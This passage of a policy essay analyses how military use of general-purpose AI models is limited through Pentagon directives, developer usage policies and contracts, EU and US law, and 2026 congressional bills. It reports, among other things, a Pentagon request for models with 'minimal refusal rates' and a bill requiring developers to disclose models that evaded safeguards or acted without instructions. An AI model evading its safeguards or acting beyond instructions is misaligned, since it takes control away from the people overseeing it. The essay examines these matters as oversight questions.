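This system is fairly thorough for a drone but fits a general-purpose model badly. A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve is a decision-support system, so it doesn't need the senior approval that the directive requires for autonomous weapons. The lawyers may not even count it as a weapon. The remaining checks are the commander's legal duties, any testing the Pentagon chooses to do, and investigation afterwards.

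### How firm the checks are

The Secretary of Defense issues Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it. In June, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to do so. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to ask what would reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). A week later, Gallego told NOTUS that Hegseth's office had not replied.

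Other internal rules are just as easy to change. Trump's June memorandum rescinded President Biden's memorandum on the same subject, signed less than two years earlier. Hegseth's January memo, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy, created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so the board could presumably waive parts of it.

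Defenders can point out that the directive's core stayed the same when the Pentagon revised it in 2023, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Michael Horowitz, the former Biden official who worked on that revision, told NOTUS he was not very worried about another revision because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said any AI policy may be out of date in six months, which is a reason to prefer rules the Pentagon can change quickly. But Horowitz also wants Congress to legislate on human judgment, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed putting the directive's review process into law.

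The word "appropriate" poses a harder problem because it has never had a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out. Leaving it open is reasonable, since no single rule would suit both a sailor who has seconds to respond to a missile and an officer who may have days to plan the bombing of a bridge. But it is hard to show that anyone has broken a rule this loose.

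The Pentagon describes the rule inconsistently. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Yet the directive, in the 2012 wording that FAS quotes, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack "without further intervention by a human operator", and it sets out a process for approving such weapons. The directive requires human judgment, but an officer could exercise that judgment when deciding to launch the weapon, hours before it attacks. Just Security argues that the directive needs tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, partly because people use "autonomous weapons" to mean different things.

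Hegseth's policies on testing work against Michael's case, because testing matters most to the argument about reliability. The January memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, and calls for new models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release. The Pentagon also proposed cutting the testing office's budget by two-thirds, though Congress has the final say. Commanders can't know that a tool will work if nobody has had time to test it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, called speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen", in remarks that PureSource News reproduced. Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is plausible for software that drafts memos but much less so for software that ranks targets.

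The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and the principles are non-binding guidance. Still, officials can hardly cite monitoring as a safeguard if they don't know whether anyone will do it.

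The outside checks have limits too. The law lets the secretary halt an inspector general's inquiry on national-security grounds, as long as Congress is told. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025. Congress demanded about 1,400 reports from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, and Michael has described using AI to draft one in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Reports drafted faster aren't necessarily worse, but a committee learns little from a report that no official has considered carefully.

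A presidential order of 20 November requires federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that the government considers privileged, Crowell & Moring reports. A committee that asks Palantir or OpenAI how the Pentagon uses a model may therefore receive less information.

### Purchased data about Americans

"Any lawful use" also covers uses that are lawful only because no law addresses them. The government's purchase of commercial data is the clearest example.

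Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records. In 2018 the Supreme Court held, in *Carpenter v. United States*, that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Some agencies maintain that the ruling does not apply when they buy similar data from brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, took that position in a 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden and said its analysts had searched purchased location data from Americans' phones five times in two and a half years.

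Five searches are not mass surveillance, and until recently the work each one took kept the number low. Amodei worries that AI models remove that limit. In a statement that Fortune (2026) summarised, he argued that a model can combine location records, browsing history and social ties, each fairly harmless alone, into a portrait of any American's life. An agency could do this for millions of people by buying data that apps collect and brokers sell, then running it through a model, without clearly breaking a law at any step. Trump's June memorandum forbids only "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", so it doesn't close this gap. Pentagon rules restrict what the department's intelligence units may collect about Americans, but the executive branch can change those rules itself.

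Michael replies that the country already has "a robust set of laws about surveillance", and that domestic spying is not the Pentagon's business because "we're not the FBI". He also finds the objection odd coming from an AI company. He told Pirate Wires, referring to Anthropic, "You guys buy databases, you guys scrape the internet at mass scale ..."

The charge of hypocrisy has some merit, but an AI company can't arrest anyone or put them on a watch list. Pirate Wires reports that the Pentagon uses commercial data to build better intelligence profiles, though it describes this as learning how people generally behave, not as tracking individuals.

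The better reply is that Congress should close the gap if it wants it closed. In 2024 the House passed a bill requiring a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. On Michael's view of democracy, that inaction is a decision of a kind, and Anthropic has no business reversing it. But the lack of a Senate vote is weak evidence that the public approves of the practice, let alone of a version in which a model reads everything. Congress also can't forbid a use it doesn't know about, and the Pentagon wants new models in service within a month.

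### What would have to be true

Much of this disagreement depends on facts that the Pentagon could supply. One is how often a supplier's restrictions have disrupted military work. The public record contains a few refusals and Michael's fear of one during a raid, but no case in which a refusal endangered troops. Another is whether testers examine each new model before targeting staff use it, and whether they have ever held one back. A third is whether any part of the Pentagon runs general-purpose models over purchased data about Americans, and on what scale. The argument about rivals depends on whether China's armed forces gain an advantage from using AI with fewer limits, which is harder to find out.

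Michael's objection to a supplier's own limits is strong if the tests are thorough and congressional committees can get straight answers, because the limits then add little. But if officials waive the tests and contractors withhold the answers, a use may be called lawful mainly because nobody outside the Pentagon has had a chance to object to it.

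## The view that developers should set limits on military use

A developer can object to a military use before it happens, because it chooses what to sell and on what terms. Amodei thinks developers should use that power, as do the Google and Microsoft employees who have protested their companies' military work. They can hold this view without believing that companies govern better than Congress. When Microsoft cut off an Israeli intelligence unit in 2025, its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft is "not a government or a country" but a company, and that every company decides what to offer its customers.

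### What developers know

The first argument for developers' limits is that developers know how their models fail. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that language models can depart from their trainers' goals or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. The developer has usually seen more of these failures than any customer. In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its proposed limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs operations.

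The Pentagon seems to accept that developers know things it doesn't. According to Biddle, its July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI require the companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" so that the military can avoid "strategic surprise". But the Pentagon bought this knowledge as advice, which officers may ignore, whereas Anthropic wanted its warning to be binding.

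Limits set by developers are easier to justify for weapons than for surveillance. If the people who trained a model think it will misidentify targets too often, they have a good reason not to sell it for an autonomous weapon. Whether the government should compile files on its citizens is mostly a political question, and engineers have no special authority on it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that developers are good judges even of the technical risks. She told Biddle that their forecasts have offered little evidence and favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She would rather rely on independent assessors, who would have less of a conflict of interest but would still need developers to give them access.

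The other argument is that developers can set limits faster than lawmakers can. A company can change its usage policy in a day. In late April 2026, when the military had been using Claude for more than a year, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that Congress was still far from passing limits on military AI. This is the better argument for limits on surveillance, because a supplier's ban can prevent harm while lawmakers are still deciding.

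### Training, monitoring and contract terms

In its September opinion, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit wrote that Anthropic uses "three distinct kinds of restrictions" to reduce misuse. The California court described them as training, safeguards that monitor the model in use, and the usage policy. On a classified network, only the training still affects the model's behavior.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse particular tasks, such as help with nuclear weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a document of principles including weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. General principles can cover requests that nobody thought to ban, but they also make it harder for customers to predict what the model will refuse. The training changes the model's weights, so its effects are present wherever the model is deployed.

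Training is an imprecise way to stop a model from being used for surveillance or targeting, because the request and any accompanying documents often don't show what the answer is for. A request to summarise one person's travel records looks harmless, and it may contain no sign that the model is doing the same for a million other people. A question about trucks at a depot could come from a supply clerk or from someone choosing what to bomb.

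Safeguards outside the model can look for patterns across many requests. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's software detects in real time activity that the company considers harmful, and sometimes intervenes. The monitoring program on Claude Gov can't intervene.

The usage policy can name purposes, so it is the natural place to ban mass surveillance. The policy for Pentagon work was already looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. Anthropic still banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but it could enforce those bans only as contract terms.

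A developer that hosts its own model can update its filters or suspend an account, so it can do more to limit military use than one that publishes its model's weights.

### How the companies' limits have changed

| Company | Earlier limit | Change | Latest known terms for the US military |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A longer list of bans in its policy for Pentagon work | Agreed to drop most of them in talks that began in fall 2025 | Kept two bans; the Pentagon excluded Claude in March 2026 |
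| OpenAI | Ban on "military and warfare" uses | Dropped the ban in January 2024 | Classified agreement of 27 February 2026: "all lawful purposes", with three stated limits |
| Google | 2018 pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance | Dropped the pledge in February 2025 | Classified agreement of April 2026: any lawful government purpose |
| Meta | Ban on military use of Llama | Made an exception for US national-security work in November 2024 | Agencies and their contractors may use Llama |
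| xAI | No comparable ban publicly known | None known | Accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems in February 2026 |

The companies that loosened their rules gave patriotic reasons. When Google dropped its pledge, two of its executives wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", according to Fortune (2025). Meta's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* made a similar argument. *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024) pointed out that the company also had a commercial reason. Meta's partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the weapons company Anduril, the Deccan Herald reported. An army that ignores licences could already use Llama, so Meta's exception for military use mattered mostly to contractors like these, which can't risk breaking a licence.

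Google's agreement appears to be looser than OpenAI's. According to Tom's Hardware, it says Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But it also requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and gives the company no right to veto lawful government decisions. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The Information, a technology news outlet, reported the agreement's terms, but Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Jerusalem Post. A source did confirm to Axios that the deal covers "all lawful use".

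xAI accepted that standard while Anthropic was still negotiating, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026).

A company can also set limits by staying out of particular projects. Google left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms in February 2026, after an internal ethics review. In what was apparently the same contest, OpenAI offered only to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, not to control drones or select targets, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). This is easier to enforce than a usage policy because the company doesn't do the work.

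### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI says its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The company's three "red lines" are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The parts of the contract it has published are weaker than the red lines suggest.

The contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The limit therefore depends on the Pentagon's own policy. Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve autonomous weapons, so the limit might not apply to a weapon they had approved.

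OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. This matters because Trump has since ordered a rewrite of the directive. But the published wording gives the directive's 2023 date only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and it is unclear whether another clause fixes the version that applies. OpenAI's decision to run its models only in its cloud probably restricts autonomous weapons more than the wording does.

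The surveillance terms improved within days. After public criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Michael to rework them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The 2 March version forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought from brokers. On paper, this addresses much of the purchased-data problem that "any lawful use" alone leaves open. The Pentagon also said its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

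The contract says the system shall not be "intentionally" used for domestic surveillance, and critics focused on the word "intentionally". A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that it was a "get out of jail free card", because officials could collect the information and call it a mistake. This criticism may be too harsh, since any large intelligence system will collect some Americans' data by accident and a contract has to allow for that, but intent is hard for outsiders to prove. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national-security lawyer at the Justice Department, said that only releasing the contract would clarify the matter.

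### What the contract records show

The contract papers that The Intercept sued to obtain show that the companies' role goes beyond supplying software. Under all four of the July 2025 deals, the Pentagon could brief developers on missions and threats, and the developers agreed to advise it on AI strategy and join its war games. An amendment of 27 February allows OpenAI engineers to work with combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations.

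Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that this closeness casts doubt on the companies' red lines. She noted that the contracts had them refining models for uses including "autonomous systems". That is a fair reason for suspicion, but the term could cover an unarmed supply drone. Close contact can also help a developer notice misuse. Whether it does depends partly on the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amendment, which the government redacted completely. The released papers on Google and xAI contain no such section, but they don't include those companies' classified-network contracts.

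Training was the only one of Anthropic's restrictions that still worked inside a classified network. A version of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon bears directly on this kind of restriction, because it describes "Mission Models" for national-security work that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny having agreed to this. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final contract left it out.

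There are reasons to doubt the denial. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the contract it received was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation within hours, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The lawyer later promised the correct document but gave no date. But government offices sometimes release the wrong file, and OpenAI's denial is specific enough that the real contract could disprove it.

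Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that would seldom refuse. The request was understandable, since the public version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and an air force has little use for a planning tool that refuses such requests. But "minimal" could mean removing a few refusals that get in the way of legitimate work, or nearly all of them. The amendment of 27 February keeps the heading about Mission Models, but all the text beneath it is redacted.

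### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a supplier cutting off a military user involved Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the National Security Agency. The services were mainly cloud storage, with some AI services.

In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, the commander of Israel's Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Microsoft engineers then helped the unit build a separate area within Azure, the company's cloud platform, where it stored recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. By July 2025, Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equal to about 200 million hours of audio, though not all of it necessarily belonged to the unit. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the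 recordings to plan airstrikes. Several also said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025, +972, the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call and the Guardian published an investigation revealing surveillance that breached these terms. The outlets had interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained leaked company documents. Microsoft had not discovered the breach itself, although it had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military and reported finding no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza.

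Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The investigators used Microsoft's own records, including financial statements and emails, and nobody opened the unit's files, to protect customer privacy. They found evidence that supported parts of the reporting, including evidence of storage in the Netherlands and use of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled those services. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

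By then the unit had probably already moved the recordings. It appears to have taken them out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not comment. Microsoft enforced its terms, but there is little evidence that this ended the surveillance.

The case led to changes inside Microsoft. Globes reported in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* that the head of Microsoft's Israeli office left in May 2026 after the inquiry. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised stricter reviews before it signs national-security contracts and said it would re-examine how it oversees staff who hold foreign security clearances. It also described a new channel for employees to report concerns anonymously.

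Employees had been raising concerns more openly. At Microsoft's annual conference in May 2025, an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech to accuse the company of helping to kill Palestinians. About a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests that year, according to The New Arab. In July, 60 investors with $80 million in shares, a tiny part of the company, demanded a review of how Microsoft monitors customers who misuse its AI. The effect of this pressure is hard to separate from that of the newspaper investigation, though Microsoft acted only after the investigation.

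### Elections, rivals and secrecy

Michael objects that nobody elected these companies. Khlaaf, who has little else in common with him, also told The Intercept that states, not corporations, should decide matters such as targeting. Smith's answer, that a company is only choosing what to sell, is convincing when the customer can buy elsewhere, but less so when one company's model is the only one cleared for classified work, as Claude was until early 2026.

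The lack of elections is also a problem for people who support the limits, because voters can't stop a company from dropping them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all dropped or loosened theirs within about a year. Employees can sometimes prevent this, as Google's did in 2018. Google employees had less success in April 2026, when more than 600, many from DeepMind, signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. News of the classified agreement broke hours after the letter appeared, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*.

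Strong evidence supports the objection that a rival will step in. Michael told reporters in September that all work on the Maven Smart System had moved off Claude months earlier, and that its users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better", Vincent reported. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Pentagon clearly has alternatives. The eight companies that signed agreements in May accepted "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. One of them, Reflection, makes open-weight models, so the Pentagon would still have a model to use even if every closed developer refused.

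But a refusal can affect the terms that rivals get. OpenAI won its stronger wording on surveillance during the public argument over Anthropic's exclusion, when the Pentagon was keen to show that it had no plans to spy on Americans. Altman probably could not have got those terms so quickly with less public attention on the issue. The effect may not have lasted, since Google's agreement just two months later was reportedly looser.

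The hardest objection to answer is that a company can't enforce its limits if secrecy keeps it from learning when a customer crosses them. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he said he didn't know, according to Biddle.

OpenAI's answer is to run its own filters and have security-cleared staff follow the work. These staff could notice things that Microsoft missed, if the Pentagon lets them see enough. But a filter that checks requests doesn't show what an officer later does with the answers, and cleared employees generally can't tell the public what they find. OpenAI could end the contract over a breach, though since the D.C. Circuit's decision it would have to consider whether the Pentagon might then exclude it too.

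## The view that civilian law and civilian agencies should set the limits

Some senators, advocacy groups and retired officers want legislatures to set the limits on military AI, and some of them also want people outside the chain of command to check that the armed forces obey those limits. All of them accept both Emil Michael's objection that nobody elected Anthropic and his critics' reply that the Pentagon can rewrite its own rules.

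The US Constitution gives Congress the power to make rules for "the land and naval Forces", so a statute on military AI would fall within its authority. The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), which summarizes a bill by Slotkin, a Democrat and former Pentagon official, argues that some command decisions are "too consequential for machines to decide", however good the machines become.

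A statute would also last longer than the other kinds of limit. The Pentagon could not escape it by switching from Claude to ChatGPT, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutory requirements. Every supplier would work under the same terms, which Michael says he wants.

Some people who favor military AI support this view. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, said that AI in target planning "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The public seems to agree in general terms. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to set the rules, 75 percent of Americans said decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. But the alternative in the poll was leaving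 those decisions "entirely to AI systems", which hardly anyone proposes, so the result is weak evidence about which law people would support.

### Where European law stops

The EU's AI Act of 2024, the most ambitious civilian law on AI, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor (Article 2(3)). Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, justifies the exemption on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to each member state and that international law is the more suitable framework for lethal force. The second reason is less convincing because international law provides no body to test the software.

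The EU AI Act requires automatic logging (Article 12) and human oversight (Article 14) for high-risk civilian systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, but not for software that ranks bombing targets for a European army.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights body with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence". Under Article 3(2), a government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect human-rights law and democratic institutions. The convention therefore places only a vague condition on an intelligence agency that profiles citizens with a general-purpose model, and no condition on an army that picks targets with the same model.

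### Where American rules stop

The US has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it has rules for its own agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and keep monitoring it. These rules do not cover national-security systems, which federal law (title 44, section 3552 of the US Code) defines to include classified systems and those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of troops. The definition excludes routine administrative software such as payroll, so the civilian rules may cover some of the office work on GenAI.mil, but not anything on the classified networks. The Pentagon is also exempt from the yearly inventory in which civilian agencies list their uses of AI.

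On 24 October 2024, President Biden tried to fill this gap with a memorandum on AI and national security. The accompanying framework prohibited agencies from removing people from decisions to use nuclear weapons. It also prohibited them from relying on AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested the system rigorously and trained staff oversaw it. The rule on casualty estimates applied to decision support, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons mostly doesn't cover.

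Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, which presumably ended the framework too. The memorandum's replacement orders the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The rules were easy to change, which is a good argument for putting such rules into a statute.

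### One model, two customers

The exemptions are easiest to apply to a product that only armies buy. They are harder to apply to general-purpose models, because a developer may sell the same model to students and to a defence ministry. Under EU law, the developer of such a model keeps most of its duties concerning how it builds and tests the model but loses nearly all of its duties concerning how the army uses it.

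The military exemption in Article 2(3) covers only systems used "exclusively" for such purposes, so a system sold for both military and civilian purposes stays within the Act, and its provider must comply (Recital 24). The Act also places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models once a model is on the EU market. Under Article 53, the developer must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and give information about the model to companies that build products on it. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable models must also try to make the model misbehave in tests, reduce any large-scale risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The EU AI Office can demand documents (Article 91) and evaluate the model (Article 92).

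This could help soldiers and civilians indirectly. If the AI Office found that a model invents details when it summarises long reports, the finding would probably apply to a military copy of the model too. But the army doesn't have to keep logs or have anyone oversee the system, and the recital makes clear that the Act doesn't restrict military use of a product with both civilian and military purposes.

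The duty to report incidents is less certain. The Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that leads, even indirectly, to outcomes such as a death. A mistaken airstrike might qualify, but the developer could argue that the army's system is outside the Act, so its failures don't count. The developer might also never learn that its model was involved.

A developer can also make a separate version for the military, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. If it sells that version only to armed forces, the exemption probably applies. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a developer's later training of a model as part of that model's life, so the AI Office could argue that it may ask about the military version. That argument is not strong, because the exemption covers products used "with or without modification".

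California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most capable models, leaves a similar gap. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so developers need not address the risks of lawful military use in their plans. The exclusion has much the same effect as the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term.

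### The 2026 bills

Congress has begun to legislate directly on the Pentagon's use of AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 included a framework for assessing AI models and a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons. Senators went further in 2026, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six of their bills.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do |
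|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Require certification and testing of autonomous weapons. Exempt some supervised systems that the secretary finds safer than the alternatives, unless Congress objects |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act | Schiff | Make a named commander accountable for each attack or class of attacks. Require tests with a realistic civilian presence |
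| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Ban three uses: nuclear launch, domestic surveillance, and lethal force without human judgment. Allow a waiver of the last ban if the system errs no more often than a person |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Require audits of high-consequence uses and extra human review of uncertain outputs |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Require records of targeting decisions, and training for operators |
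| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly, Cotton | Make the Pentagon study whether AI weakens the skills and judgment of its staff |

All the sponsors are Democrats except Tom Cotton, a Republican. But in June the Republican-majority Senate Armed Services Committee included much of this material in its draft of the annual defense bill, which it approved 18 to 9. Mark Kelly voted against the bill because of its cost and the war with Iran, even though it included his provision.

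Section 1647, the most important part, covers both autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. It would require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which in practice means being able to supervise the system, stop it, make sure it complies with the law, and understand the situation in which they are using it. This is much more specific than the Pentagon's existing phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the bill also keeps. The Pentagon would also have to sort its systems into two tiers by how much human judgment each one needs.

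The Arms Control Association reports that the bill would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic". An investigator could use the data to see which documents the model had read, what it recommended and what the officer then did. The logic is harder to record, because the reasons a general-purpose model gives for its answer may not be what caused it. An investigator who relied on them could be misled about why a strike went wrong.

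A repository would collect reports of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses, such as a wrong target that an officer catches in time, are worth including because they are probably far more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults.

The bill also bans AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Unlike Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, it does not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. A president could therefore decide to launch without AI but still choose from a list of targets that a model had drawn up.

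The other bans cover lethal force without appropriate human judgment and the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the US, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Pentagon excluded Anthropic over roughly these two limits. Just Security notes that the committee dropped the waiver that was in Slotkin's version, so the secretary could not set aside the ban on lethal force. The surveillance ban could close the gap on purchased data, although the Arms Control Association finds it less specific than the other Democrats' proposals.

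The House version would instead have the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to software for planning, "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". (Weaponeering means choosing the munition for a target.) Bryan Clark, a defense analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change", because the Pentagon used such software to plan strikes on Iran. The House text names the stages of targeting more clearly than the Senate's, but it leaves the Pentagon to write the limits. An earlier subcommittee print from the House Armed Services Committee listed the provision directly after one on deploying AI models rapidly.

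All of these bills leave the Pentagon to supervise itself. Its own testing office would run the tests, and the incident repository would serve the department rather than the public. Just Security points out that none of the Senate bills systematically requires the Pentagon to assess civilian harm before it deploys a system or to investigate harm afterwards. The Senate bills also set no minimum time for an officer to consider a recommendation, so a hurried approval could satisfy them.

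### Reports from the developers

A bill by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand would regulate the suppliers instead. It would cover AI companies with Pentagon deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). The July 2025 contracts had ceilings of $200 million, so the largest developers would probably be covered, unless the law counted only money actually spent.

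These companies would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and whether their models have evaded safeguards or acted without instructions. They would have 72 hours to report a national-security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior once they found it was material. Every 90 days they would certify that their information was still accurate.

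The bill sets strict deadlines and would give the Pentagon information about a model's failures elsewhere that the Pentagon's own tests might miss. Another bill before the U.S. Congress, S. 4656, would similarly require notice of newly discovered capabilities related to biological weapons and of unauthorized actions by a model. But under both bills, companies would report to the military. Neither bill would require that a civilian agency be told what the military does with the model, and a company that makes open-weight models without a Pentagon contract would not have to report anything.

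### The negotiated defense bill

The full Senate never passed its committee's rules. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a vote to take up the defense bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favor and 46 against. The House passed its own version eight days later. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to put strong limits into the final bill.

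On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text, which they described as a product of the committee's bill and the House's. Their announcement does not mention AI, so it does not show whether section 1647 survived. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the text that the House side published the same day, includes a section on the deputy directors and annual reports of the Pentagon's testing office, a pilot program on data security for AI systems, and a section on autonomy in unmanned ships, but none of these limits targeting.

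Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two sides had not resolved all their differences. None of the proposed limits was law when the texts came out.

### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks run by consensus, so any government can block a decision. Since 2023 an expert group has been drafting "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript (2026).

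Campaigners wanted a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) called on governments to start negotiating one at the November review conference. Reaching Critical Will's *2026 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* lists the conference as ending on 20 November, and governments reached agreement a day late. They decided to start developing rules on autonomous weapons and gave experts two years to draft a text, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

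These rules probably won't cover most military uses of general-purpose models. The expert group has worked on lethal autonomous weapons, and its earlier drafts described a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. A model that ranks 40 buildings doesn't fit that description if an officer approves the list, because a person has intervened. Stop Killer Robots itself cites reports linking military AI to civilian harm in Iran and Gaza, but those reports concern military AI "more broadly", and a treaty on autonomous weapons might not have changed anything there.

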